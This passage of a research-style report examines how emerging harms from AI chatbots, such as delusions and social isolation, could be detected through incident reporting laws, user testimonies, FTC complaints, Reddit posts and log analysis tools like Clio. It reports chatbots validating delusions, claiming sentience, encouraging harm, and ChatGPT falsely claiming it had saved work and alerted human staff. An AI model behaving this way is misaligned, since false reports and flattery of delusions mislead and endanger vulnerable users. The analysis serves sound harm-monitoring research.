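Combining reports doesn't guarantee action either. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Third parties also tend to run out of money. Dai and colleagues note that foundations fund many outside audits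 and that many of the groups behind them disappear.

They suggest that the administrator could publish summaries of what people have reported so far, which might encourage others to come forward. This would suit emerging harms particularly well. David, for example, might have recognised his friend's delusions in such a summary. But an increase in reports might then reflect the publicity rather than an increase in harm.

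### What an official scheme should ask for

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems from fields such as medicine, aviation and computer security. They recommend requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting users volunteer reports of less severe harms. They argue that if the criteria are too broad at the start, staff will receive too many trivial reports to find the important ones.

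*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends much the same combination. California's governor requested the report to help the state decide how to regulate the most advanced models. Gailmard and two of her co-authors also worked on it, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Narrow criteria seem poorly suited to finding harms that nobody has foreseen. Bommasani and colleagues would define events by their outcome, such as harm to life, property or finances, so that regulators don't have to list every possible cause. That should work when AI causes a familiar harm in an unfamiliar way. If a chatbot persuades a patient to stop taking his medicine and he ends up in hospital, the outcome qualifies even if nobody had thought of the cause. But it doesn't help when the outcome is missing from the list. Ruth hasn't been injured or lost any money,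 so her story could only be reported voluntarily, and Gailmard and colleagues warn that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting.

The California report also suggests that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. This would be a mistake if the aim is to find emerging harms, because those are the ones testing misses.

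Flaw disclosure is a different model that comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a fault tells the developer and allows time for a repair before publishing the details. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues set out how this could work for AI, with a review of the law, a classification of existing methods and a sample reporting process. Dai and colleagues describe that work as complementary to their own. They say flaw disclosure can supply individual reports but doesn't include combining them or acting on the overall pattern. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually deal with one fault at a time.

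Flaw disclosure has an advantage when several products share a fault. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) often works on other companies' models too, so a good system would pass the report on to all of them. They also support legal protection for researchers, because many companies' terms of service prohibit testing for such flaws.

But this works best for faults that a developer can reproduce, for instance by entering the same prompt. If Ruth's sister sent the company one of Ruth's conversations, an engineer would see a friendly reply to a woman talking about her day. If the chatbot caused the harm, it did so through hundreds of such replies over several months.

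Companies also have a legal reason not to keep good records of harm. McGregor explains that people who sue a company may be able to obtain its internal accounts of what went wrong. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it.

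McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because governments have long experience of sharing security information and companies are less likely to object. Governments could add other harms later. He is probably right about the politics, but slow psychological harms would then be among the last that governments collect reports on. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a much wider range of incidents and create a path to federal reporting.

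### Legal duties and public routes in late 2026

Several laws now deal with reporting harm from AI, but none gives people like Ruth a suitable place to report slow psychological harm.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Can an ordinary user report? | Would a slow psychological harm qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No, the duty is on providers | Only if it seriously damaged health and a high-risk system was involved |
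| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | No, the duty is on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Only if it was severe enough to be a serious incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | In force | Yes, by complaining to a national authority | Only if the company also broke the Act |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Yes, but only about critical safety incidents | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not yet | No |

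Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. However, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product safety laws.

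According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have changed. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers few systems or none.

OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* explains that the draft guidance counts death, serious damage to health and violations of fundamental rights, among other things, as serious incidents. A psychotic episode that put somebody in hospital might qualify as serious damage to health, but losing touch with friends almost certainly wouldn't. The high-risk category mainly covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an ordinary chatbot would probably fall outside it anyway.

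Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The company has to learn of the harm first, and Ruth plays no part unless she complains to it. Mengesha and colleagues add that no EU body has to combine or publish the reports made under Articles 55 and 73.

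Article 85 is the EU route open to the public. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as a right to complain about an infringement to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Ruth would therefore have to argue that the company broke a rule, not just that the chatbot was bad for her. The Act does prohibit AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulation, but it would be difficult to show that a chatbot manipulated her by being pleasant to talk to.

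California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these developers must report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but need not make the reports public. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a chatbot could weaken the friendships of a million people without meeting it.

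As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports of AI incidents. An American in Ruth's position could still complain to a general consumer agency such as the FTC.

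## Accounts of harm that AI users volunteer

In 2025, the public learned about chatbot-related delusions mainly from relatives who posted on Reddit, journalists who followed up on those posts, and a 25-year-old Canadian who collected accounts through a Google form. No regulator or AI company had asked for these accounts. Although nobody planned them as a test, they are the closest thing so far to a test of whether user stories can reveal a new harm from AI.

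### How chatbot delusions came to light

At least one expert had thought of the possibility. In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, raised the concern that chatbots could trigger or maintain delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Chatbots and delusions* describes this as mere speculation at the time. (His group has since searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients and found several such cases, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.)

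The early cases came from families. In March 2025, Etienne Brisson's uncle was in a psychiatric hospital, still talking to an AI companion that he believed could love him. Brisson approached policymakers, lawyers and academics, then turned to Reddit to look for similar stories (The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*). In the first week, he messaged about 25 people and received around 10 responses, six of which described deaths or hospitalisations (NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026)). His search became the Human Line Project, a support group.

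Six out of ten can't be treated as a rate, because Brisson had picked people whose posts resembled his uncle's experience and he knew what he was looking for. But within a week, and at almost no cost, he had good reason to think his uncle's case was not a one-off.

The wider public heard about the problem in May. Mind Matters quotes a Rolling Stone report on a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". A 27-year-old teacher wrote that her partner believed ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe", and many replies told similar stories about other people's loved ones. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* relayed the story on the technology site Futurism.

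The teacher, Brisson and the mother in Utah who complained to the FTC were all describing somebody else's experience. NPR's account of a man called James suggests why. James believed that ChatGPT was alive, and had spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He still believed this when he came across a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, the Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced that he was a mathematical genius. A few paragraphs in, James recognised himself. Until then he would have had no harm to report, because he thought he was rescuing ChatGPT. His friends couldn't have reported any either, because they knew only that he was excited about a project involving AI.

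At first, researchers had little to work with except press coverage. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes an early study in which King's College London and others analyzed 17 cases from the media. The people involved typically believed that they had discovered the true nature of reality, that the AI was sentient or divine, or that they had a romantic or other bond with it. Journalists choose striking cases, so a sample like this is a poor guide to other possible harms.

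### The Human Line reports

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger sample of accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. People sent these accounts through a form on the Human Line Project's website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. The form was for anyone who believed a chatbot had harmed their mental health or that of somebody they knew.

Of the 237 submissions, 137 were first-hand and 100 were second-hand. The researchers removed duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail, which excluded 31% of the first-hand submissions but only 10% of the second-hand ones. Of the 185 usable reports left, 95 were first-hand. The other 90 came mostly from close relatives (40) and partners (27).

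Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each of the 185 reports and found delusions in 102 (55%). The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102 reports, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. It did not necessarily challenge them in the other 52. The form for relatives didn't ask about validation, and only three of all the reports described a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs.

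Many of the consequences were serious. The raters counted 105 people who had become isolated, 61 whose relationships had broken down, 39 who had gone into hospital and 31 who had lost a job. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

Only 86 reports gave a month for the start of the harm, and most of those months fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released an excessively flattering update that April, along with a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, but they add that the cluster may just reflect growing use. The survey's dates could also explain much of the cluster, because people tend to report recent events and the form opened in August 2025. Anyone whose trouble began in December might not have recognised it by February, when collection ended. Even harms that began at a steady rate would therefore have seemed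 to peak around the middle of 2025.

The project's own tally is much higher. Stephen, writing for Sedona.biz, quotes a March 2026 Guardian report that the project had collected stories from 22 countries, including accounts of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations. The project also gathers accounts through its support group and private messages, which may explain the difference. An outsider can't tell how many cases appear in both totals, or whether two relatives described the same death.

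The project also has an interest in the outcome. Brisson is a co-author of the King's study, and his organisation works with lawyers who are suing OpenAI. He told The Hustle that his first reaction to his uncle's illness was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a lawsuit on behalf of many victims. People who hope to join a lawsuit have a reason to emphasise the chatbot's role. The King's researchers coded the reports independently but couldn't follow up with anyone to check them, because the project had removed all contact details to protect people's identities. They describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and make no claim about prevalence or cause.

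### What relatives report and what users report

The two kinds of report differed sharply:

| Feature | First-hand reports | Second-hand reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Use of the chatbot for companionship | 31.6% | 7.8% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

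In psychiatry, insight means a person's awareness that their beliefs or experiences may be part of an illness. Someone without it sees no harm to report. If James had written to anyone while he believed that ChatGPT was alive, he would probably have accused OpenAI of holding it captive. People like him can report the harm first-hand only after they start to doubt the delusion, which helps explain the 38-percentage-point gap in insight. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may be more likely to report severe or conspicuous cases.

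The 54-point gap on isolation is harder to interpret. A person can withdraw from everyone without thinking of it as harm, as Ruth did, while the people left behind are bound to notice. But relatives were also likely to mention isolation whatever else they wrote, because they were asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and "Isolation" was one of the boxes they could tick.

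The figures for earlier diagnoses suggest how much a form's questions can affect what people report. The second-hand form did not ask about diagnoses, and 8.9% of those reports mentioned one, 46 points lower than among first-hand reports. This gap doesn't show that relatives were describing much healthier people. Relatives also had to say whether the person had called the AI conscious or alive, so it isn't surprising that the raters found this belief in 46% of second-hand reports and 17% of first-hand ones.

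Nor did the two groups describe the same people, so the gaps can't show what any particular user overlooked.

Users knew things their relatives didn't, especially what the chatbot had written. Of the 13 reports about people under 18, 12 came from the young people themselves. Parents who didn't know their child was confiding in a chatbot could not have filled in the form.

Ruth's sister would have found this form easier than most. She could have ticked "Isolation" and described the missed dinners in the box about changes in behaviour. Ruth would have had no reason to visit a website for people whose mental health had been damaged by AI.

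### Who should interpret the reports?

The form let people tick types of harm, but it had nothing like SenseMaker's signifiers, which let people interpret their own stories. The question "What is the type of harm caused?" assumes there was harm, which some of the people affected would dispute. A moderator of the support group told NPR that people who have only recently emerged from a delusion may still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which upsets the relatives in the group. Brisson's uncle is recovering, but still feels that there was something special about it. A form with a scale for what people gained and lost from the experience could have recorded these mixed feelings. In the study of peacekeepers in Haiti, answers to a question about emotional tone showed a similar mixture in the stories of sexual misconduct.

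Instead, clinicians interpreted the accounts, and they often disagreed. Morrin and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which makes an allowance for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters agreed on delusions in 70.8% of the 185 reports, and a third rater had to decide the other 54. Kappa was 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement. Some of the disagreements were probably minor, since the raters could also choose "possibly mentioned", but the figure of 102 delusions is less certain than it looks.

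The raters agreed much better on concrete facts. Kappa was 1.00 for death by suicide, 0.80 for loss of sleep and 0.74 for admission to hospital. It was only 0.35 for recovery and for whether this was the person's first episode of a new mental illness. For harm to others, kappa was 0.27 even though the raters agreed 93.5% of the time. Hardly any reports mentioned such harm, so two raters who always answered "not mentioned" would also have agreed almost every time.

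Østergaard warned about people prone to psychosis. But Brooks says he had no history of mental illness, and only 8 of the 95 people who reported on themselves had an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. If chatbots can cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, that would be the newest harm in these reports, and a more alarming one than Østergaard described. The raters suspected a first episode in 83 reports, but this was among the judgements on which they agreed least.

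Asking people to interpret their own stories would have helped with some of this. People generally know whether they feel better, so one question about recovery would have been more reliable than two clinicians guessing from a paragraph. It wouldn't have worked for identifying delusions, because a person with a delusion is convinced that it's true. A good form would ask people whether they have recovered, but leave someone else to judge whether they were delusional.

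The form also opened too late to detect this harm early. People were already talking about "AI psychosis", and two of the form's boxes were "Psychosis" and "Delusions". Any harm that doesn't have a name yet is more likely to be in the other 83 reports, in which the raters did not clearly find delusions. The published analysis concentrates on the 102, and the free text is private, so other researchers can't search the rest for unexpected harms.

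### Complaints to a consumer agency

Some people complained to the FTC instead. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that the agency received 93 complaints about ChatGPT over roughly a year, when it had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. They ranged from subscriptions that people couldn't cancel to bad feeding advice that made a puppy ill. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints in which chatbots allegedly caused or amplified delusions and paranoia.

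The mother in Utah wrote in her complaint that she could not find a contact number for OpenAI. A person in Virginia in their early sixties reported going without sleep for over 24 hours after ChatGPT gave them detailed narratives about assassination threats and murder investigations. When the user asked whether these were real, the chatbot either said yes or gave a poetic answer that sounded like a yes. A user in Florida concluded that weeks or months of apparent spiritual guidance had been synthetic, and complained that nothing had warned them of the emotional risk.

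A complaint from Pennsylvania is more useful to an engineer. In April 2025, a subscriber with dangerously high blood pressure asked ChatGPT to save some writing. The chatbot falsely replied that it had saved everything, had reported the problem to human staff and was contacting them every hour. Brooks received the same kind of false assurance weeks later, when he wanted ChatGPT to report what had happened to him. An analyst sorting by type of harm would have put the two complaints in different categories, because one involved lost files and the other involved delusions. Someone who read both could have spotted a specific fault that OpenAI could test for and fix.

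Nobody could do that, because Brooks wrote to OpenAI and the subscriber in Pennsylvania wrote to the FTC. The FTC released the complaints it received only because journalists filed freedom of information requests, and it removed identifying details first.

Several of the complaints also use the chatbot's replies as evidence. The subscriber in Pennsylvania wrote that ChatGPT had explained its false assurances by saying it was programmed to put the brand before customers. A self-described independent researcher reported that it had admitted to being dangerous and programmed to deceive. Chatbots tend to give the answer a conversation is leading towards, so an angry user who demands a confession may well get one. The replies are therefore very poor evidence of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, though they are good evidence of what it told users.

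### Posts that nobody asked for

Far more people describe their experiences online than write to an agency. The idea of treating these accounts as a form of testing predates ChatGPT. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in its title for how ordinary users detect, understand and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it.

A well-known example is Twitter's software for cropping photos. A white researcher posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only the researcher. Other users then tried the software on their own pictures and posted evidence for and against the idea that it favoured white faces. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but had missed the problem. In another case, a team spent months reducing racial and gender bias in a program that wrote captions for images. After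 the launch, users discovered that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

Shen and colleagues argue that formal audits miss such problems because the auditors lack the relevant background, or because people use a product in unexpected ways. That seems right, although many of the people who first noticed the problems on their list, including several researchers and a programmer, were not typical users.

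The method also suits some harms much better than others. Anybody could check the Twitter claim in a minute with a different photo, so people would soon have exposed a false alarm. Ruth's case can't be checked this way, because nobody can rerun three months of her evenings. People on Reddit who suspect that a chatbot is changing their friends can compare stories, but they can't test the suspicion by experiment.

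In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai and colleagues learn more from such stories by tracking how often each subject comes up. Their system could have used this tracking to raise an alert about therapy in October 2024. The posts were public, so the system could work without OpenAI's help.

The researchers stress that posts show what people think is worth posting. Posts about programming became less frequent over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT for it had become routine. Reports of a harm could decline for the same reason. If it became normal to spend evenings with a chatbot, fewer people would mention it, and the harm would appear to be declining.

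The researchers' data cleaning could also hide a new harm. To remove spam, they dropped posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. This filter is reasonable for describing a busy forum, but a search for emerging harms would need to keep posts without replies, because the first person to describe an unfamiliar problem may well get none.

The strongest evidence for reading posts alongside usage figures comes from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5. In the following week, 1,332 of the forum's posts (27%) expressed anger at a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or complained about lost conversations. At least 406 of these (30%) involved therapy, companionship or another emotional tie. OpenAI's researchers had estimated that companionship and social or emotional issues accounted for under 2% of messages. The two percentages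 are not directly comparable, since upset people post more than contented people. Still, a company that looked only at the estimate for messages would have had little reason to expect this reaction.

Users of companion apps had already given a similar warning. Dai and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with earlier research on Reddit forums for people attached to AI companions. One study they cite, Hanson and Bolthouse (2024), covers what people wrote when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. A year before GPT-5, that study was already a starting point for anyone who wanted to know how users might respond to losing a familiar chatbot.

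### Social media performed badly in drug safety

Drug safety researchers have tested social media on a much larger scale, with discouraging results. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) reports on a European project called WEB-RADR. The researchers gathered 6.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 that mentioned any of 75 drugs. They used software to extract possible side effects from the posts, then applied the usual disproportionality statistics both to these and to VigiBase, a database of ordinary side-effect reports.

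The researchers judged the results against two lists of known problems, one of 200 safety signals that experts had validated and one of 62 changes that the FDA had made to drug labels.

| Measure | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking score, 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Ranking score, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Validated signals found early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
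| Label changes found early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The ranking score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real side effect above a randomly chosen false one, so chance would score 0.5. Millions of posts therefore did no better than chance. VigiBase wasn't impressive either, since it failed to detect about two-thirds of the validated signals before experts identified them by other means or at a later date. The comparison may also overstate VigiBase's performance if many of the validated signals first came from ordinary reports.

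Caster and colleagues concluded that this kind of monitoring performs poorly and should not take effort away from other safety work. A presentation on the project at the European Medicines Agency recommended that screening social media for signals be optional.

*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 later studies, criticises the project's software for mostly matching strings of text, a crude method even at the time. This weakness is especially serious for detecting new harms, because a program that searches for known terms would have missed the "electric head" that people described when they stopped taking paroxetine. Language models can recognise a description that uses none of the expected words, so the test would probably go better if it were repeated today.

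A more positive review, *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings*, covers 14 studies, most of which found meaningful signals between three months and nine years before regulators acted. Most of the successful studies used specialised health forums, which have more patient experiences and fewer irrelevant posts. However, the studies looked for early signs of problems that regulators later confirmed, so they give little idea of how many other signals were false alarms. Caster and colleagues' ranking score takes false alarms into account.

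The difference between general platforms and specialised forums is encouraging for AI, because the main ChatGPT forum and the Human Line group are closer to a patient forum than to the whole of Twitter. But the people who use such forums differ from those who send reports. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on a patient website with reports to the FDA. Reviewers of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin were on average ten years younger than the people in the FDA's reports. For pain linked to the drug, 2.5% of the events in the reviews were serious, compared with 38.2% in the FDA's data. Reviews are therefore a poor place to look for deaths, but they may be a good place to look for harms like Ruth's that no agency would treat as urgent.

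### Publicity, campaigns and machine-written accounts

Publicity affects all the accounts in this section. The New York Times article prompted James to seek help for something real, but an article like that can also lead people to describe an unrelated breakdown in the same terms. By November 2025, 24% of the r/ChatGPT posts that used the word "chatbot" discussed the psychological effects of chatbots, up from 1% in January 2023. Many of those posts may be opinions about the news, which a simple count would not separate from first-hand experiences.

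Dates can help rule out news coverage as the cause of a reported harm. If somebody describes a delusion that began in February 2025, a news story from that May can't have caused it, though it may have affected how they remember it. A post or saved conversation from before the story is better evidence, because the story can't have influenced what the person wrote. But more than half of the usable Human Line reports gave no month.

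Deliberate campaigns are a different problem, because a few reports can have a large effect. Suppose a database contains 400 complaints about product A, 5 of which mention a particular harm, and 5,000 complaints about other products, 50 of which mention it. The shares are 1.25% and 1%, so there is nothing to investigate. If 20 people agree on a forum to send one false complaint each, product A's share rises to 25 in 420, or 6%, which is six times the share for the other products and well above the usual threshold of two. A rival company could do this, and so could sincere campaigners who believe the harm is real but haven't experienced it.

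Defenders of AI trolled early versions of the Human Line Project's support group, which now vets people before they can join. For the study of the web form, Morrin and colleagues removed duplicates and empty responses, which filters out careless abuse but not plausible made-up stories. The Reddit posts came from 89,346 accounts, only 32 of which posted more than 50 times. A handful of prolific accounts therefore can't explain the trends, although one person can run many accounts.

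Asking for the conversation itself is a stronger safeguard. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used transcripts from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, some of whom came through the Human Line Project. The researchers read every transcript, and interviews with many of the same people supported the findings. This takes a lot of work, and the study covered 19 transcripts, according to The Hustle. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, which made sense for their study, but a search for new harms would have to keep those logs.

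A complaint written by a language model isn't necessarily fraudulent, although a model can now produce a convincing fake complaint, and even a fake transcript to support it, in seconds. One FTC complaint, from a Washington user in their thirties, is about a session in which ChatGPT first assured the user that they weren't hallucinating and later suggested that its assurances might have been hallucinations. The complaint refers to "post-recursion trauma symptoms", and its ending describes it as admissible testimony "from within the system itself". It reads as though ChatGPT wrote it, perhaps because the user still trusted ChatGPT to explain what had happened and asked it to.

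A filter that deleted machine-written reports would delete that complaint, which may have come from someone who was seriously unwell. It would also exclude reports from people who use a chatbot because they find writing difficult. An analyst could instead keep the complaint, label it as probably machine-written, and check the facts in it. It gives a date of 11 April 2025 and a session length of 57 minutes and 71 exchanges, so OpenAI could look for a matching conversation.

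## Conversation logs and feedback buttons inside AI products

Only OpenAI could check that complaint, because outsiders can't normally see its users' conversations. Like other AI companies, it can look for harm in users' ratings, comments and conversations, including the conversations of people who would never complain. Conversations cover far more people than any reporting form, but they show only what people type. Ratings have a worse record, because in April 2025 they helped cause a problem they should have revealed.

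### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, receives far too many messages for its staff to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool it built to find patterns in them. Clio works roughly as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what task the user wanted help with. It leaves out private details.
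2. Software turns each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A language model gives each cluster a title and a description, and arranges the clusters under broader headings.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or users, and a language model removes any whose description still reveals private information. Analysts browse the rest.

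In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. These results show that Clio can sort conversations on familiar topics cheaply, but they don't show that it would pick out a harm nobody expected.

Clustering can reveal a pattern that nobody has named. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked innocent, but together they exposed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. The company also ran Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it knew it could not predict every risk. However, the discoveries that Tamkin and colleagues describe mostly involve people misusing Claude rather than Claude harming people.

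The first step would probably make Ruth's conversations hard to find. If the set question is about the task, the summary of her Friday evening will be something like "chat about a day at work", much like the summaries of thousands of other friendly chats, and it won't mention that she took off her coat. Asking whether the user had given up a plan in order to chat might preserve that detail, if she mentioned it, but somebody would have to think of the question. SenseMaker's triads have the same weakness.

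Clio can also miss rare harms because it discards small clusters. If a harm appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a run on 100,000 will include about 10 cases. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. With that limit, Clio would discard all 10. A run on a million would include about 100 cases, and Clio would keep a cluster of them only if at least half landed in it. Anthropic drops the size limit for safety investigations, where its staff can trace results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

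### Why most flags can be false alarms

A classifier checks each conversation for something its designers have already defined, such as suicidal intent, so it can count cases of a known harm but can't detect new kinds of harm.

Clustering can help to improve classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers handled badly. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had often missed requests to translate sexually explicit material. The researchers treated another language model's judgement as the correct answer, so this method would not reveal mistakes that both the model and the classifiers made.

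False alarms matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 90 of them, but it would also flag 0.1% of the harmless conversations, which is about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
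| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are real. A company that published the number of flags as the number of harmful conversations would exaggerate the problem elevenfold. It can correct for this if it knows how often the classifier makes mistakes:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is 0.01%, the correct rate. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the real rate were 0.09%, the classifier would flag about 990 conversations, and a company that still assumed 0.1% would calculate a negative number of harmful conversations.

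People could read the 1,090 flagged conversations and pick out the 90. With a thousand times as many conversations, they would have over a million flagged ones to read. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the tiny group at OpenAI that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages cannot keep up.

### OpenAI's figures on distress

The best-known figures from classifiers of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October. It estimated how many users showed possible signs of three problems in a given week:

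| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number, if 800 million use ChatGPT | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The message figure for suicide also includes hints of suicidal thoughts, while the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

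OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms are likely and compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it doesn't report its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.05% of users for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. Heavy users might also be overrepresented. If one flagged message is enough to count someone, a person who sends 500 messages a week has many more chances of a false alarm than one who sends five.

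OpenAI defines a problem before measuring it. Its category of emotional reliance includes people who seem attached to ChatGPT at the expense of real-world relationships, which is close to what happened to Ruth. A classifier could count people like her, but only if they tell the chatbot what they are neglecting. By October 2025, however, newspapers had been writing about such attachments for months, so OpenAI's figures indicated the rough scale of a harm that others had already noticed.

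The company also reported that an update had reduced undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, judged against its own definitions of a good reply. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised the reported number of weekly users to over 900 million but gave no new estimates of distress. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents newer statistics from individual subscriptions and free accounts, but they cover how much people use ChatGPT and for what. OpenAI has also introduced "safety summaries", which carry earlier context forward so that ChatGPT can recognise worrying patterns across conversations that can be missed when each chat is judged separately. However, the summaries are meant to improve ChatGPT's replies to people at risk, and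 the patterns are ones that the company already knows to be dangerous.

### Logs that users donated

Researchers outside the companies can study conversations if users donate them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used 19 donated logs, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the average was over 80, so a minority must have been very long.

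The researchers developed their categories by reading the logs. They began with 53 and reduced them to 28, including the chatbot claiming to be sentient and the user expressing suicidal thoughts. A language model then applied the categories to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its agreement with the researchers' majority view (Cohen's kappa) was 0.57, only slightly below the researchers' agreement with one another, 0.61.

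About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only slightly more than half of these cases.

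The researchers read all 81 messages that the language model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 (85%). For violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 of 133 (62%). These rates are much higher than the 8% in the invented example, but the researchers had set a strict threshold for these two categories, and the users were people who had been through a crisis. Among ordinary users, real cases would be rarer and a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

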